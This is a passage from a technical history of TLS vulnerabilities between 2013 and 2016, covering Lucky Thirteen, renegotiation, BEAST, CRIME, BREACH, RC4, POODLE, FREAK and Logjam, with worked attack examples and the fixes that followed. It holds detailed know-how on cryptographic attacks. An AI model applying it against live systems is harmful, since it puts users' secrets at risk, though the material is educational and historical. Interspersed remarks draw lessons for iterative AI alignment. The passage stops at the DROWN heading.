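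In February 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson of Royal Holloway, University of London, exploited this timing difference. Their attack counts hash blocks, as Moeller had worried ten years earlier that an attack might. The hash function SHA-1 processes data in 64-byte blocks and appends at least nine bytes of its own, so 55 bytes of data fit in one block but 56 need two. The attack is called Lucky Thirteen after the 13 bytes of header information that TLS adds to the message before computing the MAC.

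A forged record might decrypt to 64 bytes, of which 20 should be the MAC. If the padding is invalid, the server assumes there is none. That leaves 44 bytes of message, and the 13-byte header brings the total to 57, so the hash takes two blocks. If the record ends in a single valid padding byte, 00, the total is 56, which still takes two blocks. But if it ends in 01 01, the total is 55, which takes only one. The server then answers slightly faster, and from this the attacker learns two bytes of plaintext.

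The difference was only about 200 nanoseconds per extra block on one processor, roughly a ten-thousandth of the gap that Canvel and colleagues had measured. Against ordinary TLS, the attacker has to be close to the server and needs a great many sessions, because each attempt still ends one. The attack was fully practical against DTLS, a variant for connections that can lose data. DTLS does not end the session after a bad record, so the attacker can repeat the measurement within one session and use known techniques to amplify the signal.

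Moeller was also right that there was no easy fix. To remove the timing difference completely, the server has to run the same instructions and read the same memory locations whatever the padding is, even though the padding determines where the message ends. In OpenSSL this took more than 500 lines of complicated code. The check would have been trivial if TLS had encrypted the message first and then computed the MAC over the ciphertext.

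The repair also created a new hole. The version for processors with built-in AES instructions read the padding in constant time but no longer checked that the record was long enough to hold both the padding and a MAC. *Curious padding oracle in OpenSSL* (2016) gives the example of a record that decrypts to 32 bytes, all FF. The last byte calls for more than 200 bytes of padding, which the record is too short to hold. The server should have rejected the record with the usual error, but it accepted the padding and then sent a different error, for a record that was too long. An attacker could once again tell from the error message alone, without precise timing, whether the server had accepted the padding, a fault OpenSSL had first fixed in 2001.

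### Hiding the symptom or removing the cause

Better constructions were available throughout. In 1998, Bleichenbacher pointed to a new RSA padding. In 2001, Krawczyk gave the right order for encryption and authentication. Black and Urtubia (2002), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, extended Vaudenay's attack to other padding schemes and recommended authenticated encryption. TLS did not offer it until version 1.2 in 2008.

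Patching the old constructions was sensible because a server's operator could hide an error message alone, and existing browsers would still connect. A new padding scheme, or a new order of encryption and authentication, does nothing until both ends support it. In the short run the patch protected far more people, which is why Moeller, who understood the problem well, was willing to settle for a less thorough change.

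Every later program had to conceal again whether the padding was valid, and several attempts failed or opened new holes. Replacing a construction doesn't guarantee security either. In 2001, James Manger showed that careless implementations of the new RSA padding could also leak information through their errors. But encrypting first and then computing the MAC leaves much less to get wrong, because the receiver rejects an altered record before decrypting it or checking its padding, so there is no padding result to conceal.

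This history is awkward for the iterate-and-patch view of AI alignment, even though none of these attacks put TLS beyond repair. Researchers found the faults, explained them correctly and often proposed the right remedy within months. Even with feedback this good, the protocol took more than a decade to drop the faulty parts. AI developers who respond to a fault by training a model until the fault stops showing up in tests may be hiding a symptom in the same way, and they would have much less idea of the cause than Moeller had.

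Later in 2013, after Lucky Thirteen, members of the TLS working group were still arguing in a thread called *padding bug* about whether to encrypt before computing the MAC. One of them pointed to a list of past security advisories for GnuTLS, another TLS library, and said that this order would have prevented a number of the flaws. The IETF published encrypt-then-MAC in 2014 as an optional extension, which helped only when both the client and the server supported it. TLS 1.3 later removed RSA key exchange and the CBC suites.

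## BEAST, CRIME and the withdrawal of RC4, 2009 to 2015

When researchers began publishing a new series of attacks in 2009, most of the web still ran TLS 1.0, which dated from 1999. Several of the attacks exploited weaknesses that specialists had described years earlier. TLS 1.1 had fixed one of those weaknesses, but hardly anyone used it.

### Renegotiation: joining two connections

The first attack exploited renegotiation, which lets a client and server run a new handshake inside an open connection. Marsh Ray of PhoneFactor found the flaw, which became public in November 2009. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *RFC 5746*, notes that most security holes affect one program, whose makers can patch it, but this one was in the protocol itself.

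The client and server encrypted the new handshake with the old keys, but nothing in it depended on the old handshake. The server therefore could not tell whether the same client had carried out both. To see how an attacker could use this, suppose a customer's browser tries to connect to a bank. A man in the middle holds back the browser's first message, opens a separate TLS connection to the bank, and sends the start of a request:

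```
GET /pay?to=Mallory HTTP/1.1
X-Ignore: 
```

The second line is deliberately unfinished. The attacker then passes the browser's handshake to the bank through the open connection. For the browser this is a first handshake, but the bank's server treats it as a renegotiation. Once it is over, the attacker can no longer read or change anything. The browser sends its own request, and the server adds it to the text it already has:

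```
GET /pay?to=Mallory HTTP/1.1
X-Ignore: GET /balance HTTP/1.1
Cookie: id=7f3a
```

A cookie is a short text that a website gives the browser when a user logs in, and the browser sends it back with every request to identify the user. Here the server treats the first line of the customer's request as the contents of a meaningless header, and accepts the customer's cookie as authorising the attacker's payment.

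*Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension* (Rescorla, Ray and colleagues, 2010) fixed this by tying each handshake to the one before it. The client and server remember the check values from their last Finished messages and repeat them in an added field when they renegotiate. In a first handshake the field is empty. In the attack on the bank, the browser would send an empty field where the server required the 12-byte check value from the attacker's handshake, so the server would end the connection.

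The IETF published the extension in February 2010, three months after the flaw became public. But some old servers wrongly broke off the handshake if they received any extension, so a client could instead send the same signal listed as a cipher suite, because servers reliably ignored suites they did not recognise.

A server could protect itself immediately by refusing to renegotiate. A browser, however, could not distinguish the attack from an ordinary handshake with a server that lacked the extension. It had to either refuse to connect to all such servers, including many that were safe because they never renegotiated, or accept the risk. Rescorla and colleagues acknowledged that no client behaviour would guarantee both security and full compatibility until servers had upgraded.

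### BEAST: guessing a cookie one byte at a time

On 23 September 2011, Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo demonstrated BEAST, an attack that recovers a login cookie from an encrypted connection. With the cookie, an attacker can use the victim's account without knowing the password.

BEAST exploits the predictable starting values of CBC encryption in TLS 1.0, where each record starts from the last ciphertext block of the one before. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether an earlier plaintext block, P_i, was equal to some guess x. The browser originally computed

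`C_i = E(P_i XOR C_{i-1})`

The attacker gets the browser to encrypt the block `x XOR C_{i-1} XOR L` next, where L is the last ciphertext block the browser has sent. The browser XORs this block with L before encrypting it, so the two copies of L cancel and the cipher receives `x XOR C_{i-1}`. If the guess x is right, the cipher has already received this input, so the browser sends C_i again.

This test is almost useless if the attacker has to guess a whole block, because a 16-byte block has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values (Tor Project, *Tor and the BEAST SSL attack*). Duong and Rizzo (2011), in *Here Come The ⊕ Ninjas*, made it practical by moving the boundaries between blocks. The attacker lures the victim to a malicious web page, which makes the browser send requests to the target site. The attacker can't read these requests but can choose the path, the part of the address after the site's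 name. Each extra letter in the path pushes everything after it along by one byte. With a path of the right length, one block contains a single unknown byte of the cookie, and the attacker knows the other 15 bytes.

For example, take a cipher with 8-byte blocks and a header that reads `Cookie: id=7f3a`. The attacker knows everything except the value, and has chosen the path so that one block consists of `ie: id=` and the first character of the value. In the recorded ciphertext, the block before this one ends in the byte 0x52. The last ciphertext block the browser has sent ends in 0xC4.

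1. The attacker guesses that the character is "7", or 37 as a byte. Since 37 XOR 52 XOR C4 is A1, the attacker prepares a block ending in A1, and computes its other seven bytes in the same way from the known text.
2. The malicious page adds this block to a request that the browser is still sending. The browser XORs the last byte with C4 before encrypting, which gives 65.
3. In the original request, the browser XORed the cookie's character with 52. If the character is "7", that also gave 65, so the cipher now receives the same eight bytes as before and produces the same block. The attacker sees the repeat on the network and knows that the guess was right.

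If the attacker had guessed "4", the last byte would have been 66 instead of 65, and the cipher would have produced a different block. After finding the first character, the attacker shortens the path by one letter, which moves the next character into the same position.

BEAST takes an average of 128 guesses to recover a byte that can have any value, and at most 16 to recover each character of a hexadecimal cookie. Unlike Vaudenay's padding attack, it causes no errors that would end the session, because the browser encrypts every record correctly.

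The hardest part was step 2, since browsers do not normally let a web page add data to a request in progress. Duong and Rizzo found three browser technologies that allowed it: WebSocket, Java and Silverlight. WebSocket's designers then made an unrelated change that stopped the attack there, so the demonstration relied on Java. Schneier's *Man-in-the-Middle Attack Against SSL 3.0/TLS 1.0* quotes a news report that the attack needed half an hour or more for a secret of over 1,000 characters.

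### Sixteen years of warnings

The flaw that BEAST exploited was known before Duong and Rizzo's work. Phillip Rogaway warned in 1995 that predictable starting values made CBC insecure. In a February 2002 email about SSH, Wei Dai described the test for a guessed block. Bodo Moeller of OpenSSL showed that the problem applied to TLS, and Gregory Bard published papers in 2004 and 2006 on how an attacker might exploit it. Duong and Rizzo found Bard's work only after they had independently arrived at much the same scenario.

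The IETF fixed the flaw in April 2006 with TLS 1.1, but five years later the fix protected almost nobody. On the day of the BEAST demonstration, Ristic (2011) wrote in *SSL Survey* that "virtually none" of the websites supported TLS 1.1 or later. Computerworld's *Red alert HTTPS has been hacked* cites early surveys that found less than 1 per cent did. Chrome and Firefox did not support these versions either, because their shared TLS library did not. People had already been asking Mozilla for support since March 2008.

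Neither browser makers nor server operators had much reason to upgrade first, and upgrading both browsers and servers would not have been enough. ImperialViolet's *Chrome and the BEAST* (2011), a post by the Chrome engineer Adam Langley, explains that some faulty servers failed to connect unless the browser dropped back to SSL 3.0. Browsers therefore retried with SSL 3.0 after a failure, and a man in the middle could deliberately cause a failure to trigger this retry.

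Duong and Rizzo thought the world had ignored the earlier papers because none of them included a practical exploit. That seems right, and there was some reason to ignore them. The attacker needed a fast connection in the middle of the victim's traffic, typically on the same wireless network. Langley pointed out that someone in that position had easier options, such as keeping the victim on an unencrypted version of the site. But people had also judged the attack impractical by what browsers could do at the time, and browsers kept gaining features that gave attackers new ways to exploit the same flaw.

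BEAST is a worrying precedent for correcting AI systems as their faults appear. Specialists had explained the fault correctly and the IETF had published a fix, but almost nobody installed it until researchers demonstrated the attack on stage by stealing a cookie. The researchers had told browser makers about the attack months earlier, so the makers could start on a repair before criminals had the exploit. Waiting for a demonstration would be much more dangerous with AI systems if the first convincing one were a disaster.

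### Splitting the first byte

The browser makers needed a repair that would work with existing servers. For years, they could have sent an empty record before each real one. Even an empty record contains a MAC, which an attacker can't predict, so the real record starts from an unpredictable block. The specification allowed this, but some faulty servers could not handle empty records. According to the Tor Project, OpenSSL's manual called it "usually safe" to turn the protection off. After hearing from Duong and Rizzo, the Chrome team tried empty records again but dropped the fix because too many sites still failed.

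Xuelei Fan suggested a small variation that caused less trouble. The browser sends the first byte of an n-byte message in one record, instead of sending an empty record, and then sends the remaining n−1 bytes in a second record. The attacker may control that first byte, but the MAC that follows it is still unpredictable, and so is the starting value of the second record.

The Chrome team was already testing the split when BEAST became public. Ivan Ristic tried to revive the attack himself, and reported in Qualys' *Is BEAST Still a Threat?* (2013) that most major browsers had adopted the split by September 2013. The exception was Apple, which seemed to have included the split in OS X Mountain Lion but left it switched off, and which said nothing publicly about the problem.

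Ristic also found that Java still let a malicious page send data to other sites, because the original fix had been "botched". Only Java's own TLS code, which had adopted record splitting, stopped BEAST from working by this route. Even so, the exploit prompted far more repair in two years than the revised standard had in five. Two years after the attack was shown, only about 18 per cent of the servers that Qualys tracked supported TLS 1.2.

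### CRIME: reading a secret from its length

Duong and Rizzo presented CRIME at the same conference in September 2012. It recovers cookies by measuring how well the browser's requests compress. TLS could compress data before encrypting it, and encryption does not hide the compressed length.

Compression works partly by replacing repeated text with a short reference to its first appearance. Suppose a compressor replaces any repeat of three or more characters with a two-character reference, written `<>` below. A malicious page makes the browser request the path `/id=4`, and the browser adds the cookie `id=7f3a`. Because the text `id=` appears twice, the compressor shortens the second copy:

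```
GET /id=4 Cookie: id=7f3a     25 characters
GET /id=4 Cookie: <>7f3a      24 characters after compression
```

Next the page requests `/id=7`. Now four characters repeat instead of three, and the reference replaces one more:

```
GET /id=7 Cookie: id=7f3a     25 characters
GET /id=7 Cookie: <>f3a       23 characters after compression
```

The attacker can't read either message, but sees that the second is one character shorter and infers that the cookie's value starts with 7. The next guesses are `/id=70`, `/id=71` and so on. The attack worked on every version of TLS and could take as few as six requests per byte of the cookie, according to *CRIME Attack Uses Compression Ratio of TLS Requests as Side Channel*.

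This weakness was also old. John Kelsey had described attacks of this type in 2002, as Help Net Security's *CRIME, TIME, BREACH and HEIST* recounts. The IETF nevertheless added DEFLATE, a widely used compression method, to TLS through *Transport Layer Security Protocol Compression Methods* (Hollenbeck, 2004). The standard itself warned that an attacker who saw the length of compressed data might learn something about its contents. It advised users to take this into account but did not explain how.

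The repair was easy this time because few people used TLS compression, and either the client or the server could turn it off and still connect to the other. The latest versions of Chrome and Firefox had it turned off by the end of September, and Microsoft said that Internet Explorer had never been vulnerable.

### BREACH: the same leak above TLS

Websites also compress their pages before handing them to TLS, so turning off TLS compression did not solve the problem, although many people concluded that it had. Gluck, Harris and Prado (2013) showed this in *BREACH*, which targets the pages that websites return rather than the browser requests that CRIME targeted. BREACH works with any version of TLS and any cipher suite. Duong and Rizzo had anticipated the possibility of such an attack in their CRIME slides.

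A website is vulnerable if it compresses a page that contains both a secret and some text from the visitor's request. Microsoft's Outlook Web Access, a website for reading email, sent compressed pages that contained a secret token and repeated the address the browser had asked for. The browser had to send the token back with important requests to prove that they came from the site's own pages and not from a malicious one. An attacker could put guesses at the token in the address and measure the length of the encrypted page. Gluck and colleagues recovered the whole token about 95 per cent of the time, often in under 30 seconds.

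Unlike the toy version, DEFLATE also gives common characters shorter codes, so a wrong guess can shorten the page just because it is a common letter. Duong and Rizzo had solved this by trying each guess in two positions, once right after the known text and once after some padding. Only a correct guess makes the page shorter in the first position than in the second. In an example from Gluck and colleagues, the page is 99 bytes long with "a" right after the known text and 100 with "a" after the padding. With "b" it is 98 both times, so the right guess is "a".

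Turning off compression would also stop BREACH, but it would make many websites much slower. Adding a random amount of padding to each page does not help much, because the attacker can repeat each request and average the lengths. A site can mask the secret S by generating a fresh random string P for every page and sending P followed by P XOR S. The browser can recover S, but the secret never appears in the page in a form that a guess could match. Masking doubles the length of the secret, and every site's developers have to implement it themselves.

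Gluck and colleagues knew of no "clean, effective, practical solution" to the leak from compressed web pages. In August 2013, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Note VU#987798* described it as a significant unmitigated problem that attackers could already exploit. The designers of TLS could remove compression from the protocol, but they couldn't control what websites did with data before encrypting it. The fix for CRIME removed compression only where Duong and Rizzo had demonstrated the leak, so secrets and attacker-supplied text were still compressed together elsewhere.

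### The move to RC4

BEAST also gave website operators a reason to use RC4, though this effect took longer to appear. The record split had to happen in the browser, and operators could not make their visitors update. They could, however, choose a cipher that BEAST did not affect. The attack worked only on CBC, which the stream cipher RC4 did not use, and nearly every browser supported RC4.

Ristic (2011), in *Mitigating the BEAST attack on TLS*, told operators that preferring RC4 was the only reliable defence, and that there was "little to no evidence" that RC4 was insecure in TLS. The internet services company Cloudflare gave the same advice, as it later acknowledged in *Killing RC4 (softly)* (2014). Google's servers already preferred RC4, partly because of the history of problems with CBC. Lucky Thirteen, the timing attack on CBC padding published in February 2013, gave operators another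 reason to switch to RC4. By then RC4 protected around half of all TLS traffic, according to an analysis of 16 billion connections.

Cryptographers had known since at least 2001 that RC4's keystream, the sequence it XORs with the message, was not quite random. Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir found that its second byte is 0 for about one key in 128, twice as often as it should be. XORing a byte with 0 leaves it unchanged. If a browser sends the letter A as the second byte in 65,536 sessions, each with a new key, a typical byte value should appear there about 256 times in the ciphertext, but A should appear about 512 times. An attacker can therefore identify the letter by counting bytes, without finding any of the keys.

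This bias was harmless in TLS because the second keystream byte always encrypts part of a Finished message, which differs in every session. Other biases were much weaker, and nobody had worked out whether they mattered in TLS. In March 2013, AlFardan, Bernstein and three colleagues announced that these weaker biases did matter. In *On the Security of RC4 in TLS* (2013), they measured the biases in each of the first 256 keystream bytes and combined them. With 2^26 sessions (about 67 million), they recovered each of the first 40 bytes of a repeated message more than half the time. With 2^32 sessions (about 4.3 billion), they recovered each of the first 220 bytes more than 96 per cent of the time.

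Browsers usually send cookies later than that, so the researchers also developed an attack using weaker biases that occur throughout the keystream in pairs of neighbouring bytes. This attack recovered a 16-byte cookie in all 128 trials, using about 14 billion (13 × 2^30) encryptions. A malicious page could make Firefox send 6 million requests an hour on their network, so they estimated that the attack would take about 2,000 hours. They did not consider it a practical threat yet, but they expected others to improve it and recommended that everyone stop using RC4 as soon as possible.

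An eavesdropper only had to record enough encryptions of the same secret for these attacks to work. Unlike BEAST or Lucky Thirteen, they did not require altering records or measuring tiny delays. There was also no fix equivalent to the record split. The researchers discussed several countermeasures with browser makers, but these mostly slowed the attacks, and dropping the weak first part of the keystream would have required clients and servers everywhere to change together.

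### When the workaround became the problem

Operators now had to choose between CBC suites, which were vulnerable to BEAST in old browsers, and RC4, which was weak in all browsers. The AES-GCM suites in TLS 1.2 avoided both problems. But in June 2013 only 15.1 per cent of 170,000 surveyed websites supported TLS 1.2, and most major browsers did not support it.

The original advice to use RC4 was reasonable given what people knew in 2011, and even those who gave it were not enthusiastic. Qualys's *RC4 in TLS is Broken* (2013) says that operators had adopted RC4 "grudgingly". The larger mistake was to keep pushing RC4 after the situation had changed. At the beginning of 2013, when most browsers had already fixed BEAST, Qualys's popular website test began marking down sites that did not use the RC4 workaround. The new attacks on RC4 came out shortly afterwards. Qualys stopped penalising sites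 without the workaround that September, once Ristic had concluded that BEAST no longer worked in practice.

The rules for card payments were slower to change. Companies that handle these payments have to pass security scans, which relied on a standard severity score for each known flaw. BEAST scored 4.3, high enough to fail a site that allowed CBC with TLS 1.0. The RC4 flaw scored lower, although it was more serious in practice. GNOME's *RC4 vs. BEAST* describes how these scores left some operators with only RC4 for visitors who used TLS 1.0, even though browsers already prevented BEAST and could not make RC4 safe.

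Browser makers and server operators also kept each other from dropping RC4. According to slides for an IETF meeting, browser makers could not disable it because so many servers used it. In February 2015 the IETF banned the cipher in every version of TLS. *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites* (Popov, 2015) forbids clients to offer RC4 and servers to select it, and requires a server to end the handshake if the client offers nothing else. It gives as its reason that attacks were "on the verge of becoming practically exploitable".

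The IETF had therefore banned RC4 before anyone had a practical exploit, whereas hardly anybody had acted that early on BEAST. It had firmer evidence this time, because AlFardan and colleagues had run their attack against real browsers and estimated how long it would take. But the ban did not itself change any software. In March 2015, a month later, RC4 still protected about 30 per cent of TLS connections, although a January survey had found that fewer than 1 per cent of sites supported only RC4.

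Meanwhile, Garman, Paterson and van der Merwe (2015), in *Attacks Only Get Better*, targeted passwords instead of cookies. Some programs send a password near the start of each connection, where RC4's biases are strongest, and people choose some passwords far more often than others. By combining the biases with lists of leaked passwords, they needed about 2^26 encryptions, compared with roughly 2^34 for the earlier attack on cookies. With that many, they expected to find a six-character password within five guesses 44.5 per cent of the time, and within 100 guesses 64.4 per cent of the time. They estimated the attack would take about 300 hours, down from 2,000. Later in 2015, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens decrypted a cookie under realistic conditions with a still more practical attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Exploit RC4 Flaws in NOMORE Attacks Against Real Devices*.

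## POODLE, FREAK, Logjam and DROWN: attacks through outdated options, 2014 to 2016

Between 2014 and 2016, researchers broke connections between up-to-date programs by exploiting options from the 1990s that almost nobody still needed. A website that dropped SSL 3.0 would lose any visitors whose software supported nothing newer, while keeping it seemed harmless because the handshake should pick the best version and cipher suite that both ends share. CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers* reports that security professionals saw no threat even in servers that accepted SSL 2.0, since modern browsers would never use it. SSL 3.0 had replaced SSL 2.0 in 1996, but SSL 2.0 was not officially deprecated until 2011.

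Export ciphers survived in much the same way. SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 included export suites that used 40-bit encryption keys and RSA keys or Diffie-Hellman primes of at most 512 bits. The US relaxed its export rules in 2000, TLS 1.1 deprecated the suites in 2006, and the main browsers stopped offering them. But the code stayed in the TLS libraries, and in 2015 more than a quarter of web servers that used TLS still accepted export RSA.

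### How browsers fell back to old versions

Some faulty servers broke off the connection when a browser announced a version they did not recognise, instead of answering with an older one. To keep these sites reachable, browser makers had their browsers try again with TLS 1.1, then TLS 1.0, then SSL 3.0. Möller, Duong and Kotowicz call this a "downgrade dance" in *This POODLE Bites* (2014).

A browser can't tell a faulty server from an attacker blocking the connection, so a man in the middle can force it down to SSL 3.0 just by blocking the first few attempts. The Finished messages don't reveal this because each attempt is a separate handshake, and in the last one the browser itself announces SSL 3.0 as its highest version. When Google's *This POODLE bites* made the attack public in October 2014, SSL 3.0 was nearly 18 years old, and nearly all browsers still supported it.

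### POODLE: padding that nobody checked

POODLE ("Padding Oracle On Downgraded Legacy Encryption") combines this fallback with a flaw in SSL 3.0's padding. Google researchers Krzysztof Kotowicz, Thai Duong and Bodo Möller found it. Duong had also worked on BEAST and CRIME, and Möller is the OpenSSL developer whose name is spelled Moeller in earlier documents.

In TLS, all the padding bytes must have the same value, but SSL 3.0 fixes only the last one, which gives the length of the padding. The other bytes can have any value, and the MAC does not cover them. With 16-byte blocks, a full block of padding is 15 arbitrary bytes followed by 0F (15 in hexadecimal). If the last byte is 0F, the server discards the whole block, whatever else is in it.

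As in BEAST, a malicious web page makes the victim's browser send requests to the target site. The attacker chooses the requests' length so that the record ends in a full block of padding and the first unknown byte of the cookie is the last byte of an earlier block. The attack then goes as follows.

1. The attacker replaces the final ciphertext block, which contains the padding, with a copy of the block that contains the cookie byte, and sends the altered record to the server.
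2. The server decrypts the copied block and XORs it with the ciphertext block that is now in front of it. The result is effectively random, so its last byte is 0F about once in 256 attempts. Any other value almost always makes the server look for the MAC in the wrong place and reject the record.
3. When the server accepts the record, the attacker knows that the last byte was 0F, and can work backwards to the cookie.

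For example, suppose that in the accepted attempt the block before the padding ended in 6A, and the block before the one containing the cookie byte ended in 52. Reversing the cipher on the copied block must have given a last byte of 0F XOR 6A, which is 65. The server would have XORed this byte with 52 if the block were in its original place, so the cookie byte is 65 XOR 52, which is 37, the character "7".

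A rejection ends the connection, and the browser's next request uses new keys, so each attempt has an independent 1 in 256 chance of succeeding. Finding one byte takes 256 requests on average, though the chance of finding it within the first 256 is about 63 per cent. An eight-byte secret takes an average of 2,048 requests. After each success, the malicious page makes the path one byte shorter and the body of the request one byte longer, which moves the next cookie byte into position without changing the total length.

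Programmers could resist Vaudenay's padding attack by hiding the reason for an error. This didn't work against POODLE, because the attacker only needs to know whether the server accepted the record, which a working server can't hide. Möller and colleagues saw no reasonable workaround. The only other encryption in SSL 3.0 was RC4, which was also weak, so they concluded that SSL 3.0 had no secure cipher suites left.

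### The fallback signal and the end of SSL 3.0

Disabling SSL 3.0 at either end stopped POODLE completely. For anyone who could not do that yet, Google's researchers recommended that browsers send the server a signal when they fall back to an older version. *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) made this signal a standard in April 2015. To send it, the browser adds the bytes 56 00 to the list of cipher suites in its retry. These bytes do not correspond to any real suite, so old servers ignore them. An updated server refuses the connection if it supports a higher version than the one in the retry.

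Suppose the browser and server both support TLS 1.2, and an attacker blocks every connection attempt until the browser offers SSL 3.0. That last attempt includes the signal, and the server supports a newer version, so it ends the connection. An old server that supports nothing newer than SSL 3.0 still accepts the connection. Paul Kocher had used much the same idea almost twenty years earlier to detect a forced fallback to SSL 2.0.

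The signal works only if both ends support it, and the standard recommended but did not require it. When a new version has just come out, a browser maker may prefer an unprotected fallback to a failed connection. If a few of the servers behind one website still failed on new versions, a browser's retry might reach an updated server, which would refuse it. Moeller and Langley therefore advised operators to update all the software before switching on the new version. They also warned that the signal was no substitute for servers that negotiate versions correctly.

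SecurityWeek reported at the time that the publicity might speed up the end of SSL 3.0. The IETF banned SSL 3.0 in June 2015, eight months after POODLE and sixteen years after TLS 1.0 replaced it.

### FREAK and the study of state machines

A systematic test of TLS software uncovered FREAK, which became public in March 2015. A TLS program contains a state machine, the code that tracks which messages may come next. The TLS standard gives the order of messages for each type of handshake, but leaves programmers to combine the types in one program.

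This is easy to get wrong. Suppose one handshake is message A followed by B, and another is C followed by D. A programmer might write code that accepts A or C, then B or D. That code handles both handshakes, but it also accepts A followed by D, a handshake that nobody designed or analysed.

Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, looked for such errors by taking valid sequences of messages and leaving out a required message, repeating one, or switching to a different type of handshake partway through. A correct program should refuse to continue when it receives an altered sequence. They tested eight libraries, including one they had built and formally verified themselves, and found serious flaws in six. The table gives the number of altered sequences that exposed a bug in each library except their own.

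| Library | Client | Server |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 3 of 83 | 6 of 94 |
| GnuTLS | 0 of 83 | 2 of 94 |
| SecureTransport (Apple) | 3 of 83 | not listed |
| NSS (Firefox) | 9 of 83 | not listed |
| Java | 6 of 71 | 46 of 94 |
| Mono | 32 of 35 | 34 of 38 |
| CyaSSL | 19 of 41 | 20 of 47 |

Many of these bugs were harmless, but a few were disastrous. Java and CyaSSL clients let a server skip almost the whole handshake. An attacker could send such a client PayPal's certificate, which is public, and go straight to the Finished message. The Java client checked that message using an empty master secret, which the attacker could also use. It then accepted unencrypted data from the attacker as if it had come securely from PayPal. Wagner and Schneier had found a similar but less serious bug in Netscape's code in 1996.

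FREAK, named for "factoring RSA_EXPORT keys", exploited a different mistake, in clients built on OpenSSL, SecureTransport or Mono. In an export RSA handshake, the server sends a temporary 512-bit RSA key, signed with its long-term key. An ordinary RSA handshake has no such message, but these clients accepted one anyway and used the weak key in place of the strong one in the certificate.

1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA. The attacker asks the server for export RSA instead, passing on the browser's random data.
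2. The server sends its 512-bit key, signed together with the random data from both ends.
3. The attacker tells the browser that the server has chosen ordinary RSA, then passes on the signed key.
4. The browser encrypts the premaster secret with the 512-bit key. An attacker who has factored that key can decrypt the secret, forge the Finished message and impersonate the site.

Factoring a 512-bit key took hours, far too long to do during a handshake, but many servers generated one temporary key and reused it until they restarted, often for days. An attacker could download the key, factor it, and then impersonate the site for as long as the server kept using it. Nadia Heninger factored the keys of several prominent sites within hours on computers rented from Amazon.

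Libraries from Microsoft and IBM also had the same bug. The vulnerable browsers included Internet Explorer, Safari, Chrome and Opera, although none of the main browsers still offered export suites. The libraries' makers fixed all the bugs that Beurdouche and colleagues had exploited. OpenSSL's state machine had grown over 17 years as programmers added versions and features. Partly because of this work, OpenSSL's developers rewrote it from scratch for their next major release.

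### Logjam: a weak prime with a valid signature

Logjam, announced two months after FREAK, similarly downgraded Diffie-Hellman key exchange to export strength. This time the flaw was in the protocol, not in the clients. A server's key message looks the same in an export handshake as in an ordinary one, and the server's signature covers its Diffie-Hellman values and the random data but not the cipher suite. Wagner and Schneier had exploited nearly the same omission in SSL 3.0 in 1996.

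Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe how a man in the middle changes the messages:

| Message | As sent | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| ClientHello | Browser offers ordinary Diffie-Hellman | Offers the server only export Diffie-Hellman |
| ServerHello | Server selects export Diffie-Hellman | Changes this to ordinary Diffie-Hellman |
| Server's key message | Signed 512-bit p, with g and g^X mod p | Passes it on unchanged |
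| Client's key message | g^Y mod p | Raises it to the power X to get the shared secret |
| Finished | Browser's check value | Replies with a forged check value from the server |

The browser accepts the third message because the signature is valid and browsers at the time allowed primes that short. The server and the browser have now seen different handshakes. The Finished messages should reveal this, but an attacker who finds the server's secret X in time can forge them.

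### Why one computation broke many connections

Finding X would normally take too long during a handshake. But an attacker can do most of the computation in advance, because it depends only on the prime and not on the connection.

The small Diffie-Hellman example used earlier, with p = 23 and g = 5, shows how. The server sent 8 and the client sent 17. Suppose the attacker has already worked out that 5^2 mod 23 is 2. That one fact about the prime 23 is enough to find both secrets. Since 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, the server's secret exponent is 2 + 2 + 2, or 6. The client's 17 is not a power of 2, but multiplying it by 5 gives 85, which leaves remainder 16 when divided by 23. Since 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, its exponent is 8. Multiplying by 5 added 1 to the exponent, so the client's secret exponent is 7.

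The number field sieve, the best method for large primes, is a far more elaborate version of this. It first builds a database of exponents for many small numbers, which takes most of the time, and then expresses any target in terms of those numbers. For a 512-bit prime, Adrian and colleagues needed about a week to build the database. They collected the raw material in less than a day on 2,000 to 3,000 idle processor cores, then spent five days solving the resulting equations on a cluster of 36 machines. After that, breaking each connection took 70 seconds on average and at most 206. By 2017, better software and hardware had reduced the week to about two days.

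This was worth doing because so many servers used the same primes. In March 2015, 8.4 per cent of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains accepted export Diffie-Hellman. Of these, 82 per cent used a prime built into the Apache web server, and 10 per cent used the default from an Apache add-on. Two weeks of computation therefore covered 92 per cent of the vulnerable sites. A FREAK attacker, by contrast, has to factor each server's key separately. The computer that broke a Logjam connection in 70 seconds would have needed about four days to factor one 512-bit RSA key.

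Most browsers gave up on a handshake in less than 70 seconds, but attackers could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending warnings that only reset its timer. Attackers also had more time because some servers reused X instead of choosing a new one for each connection. Microsoft's library kept the same value for two hours.

Sites that had disabled export ciphers often used shared 1024-bit primes. In 2015, the researchers estimated that a machine for breaking one such prime would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. By 2019 they had reduced this to about $13 million for hardware that could process one prime a year, though the formula behind this figure can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Their estimate for 768-bit primes had been too high. They predicted that breaking one would take 37,000 years of work on a single processor core, but another team did it in 2016 with about 5,000.

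An attacker with the database for the most common 1024-bit prime could have eavesdropped on connections to 17.9 per cent of the popular HTTPS sites without altering any messages. The attacker could also have decrypted traffic recorded earlier, despite forward secrecy. Leaked documents about the US National Security Agency's decryption of private network traffic are consistent with such an attack but do not prove it.

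Mathematicians had long known that they could reuse the computation for a prime. The people building servers apparently didn't know this, and many cryptographers didn't know how few primes the internet depended on. Hardly anyone had put together the two facts needed to notice the danger.

Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes, which protected their users from Logjam even on sites that had changed nothing. Chrome later dropped this form of Diffie-Hellman in favour of elliptic curves, where computing in advance helps an attacker much less.

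### DROWN: decrypting new connections through SSL 2.0

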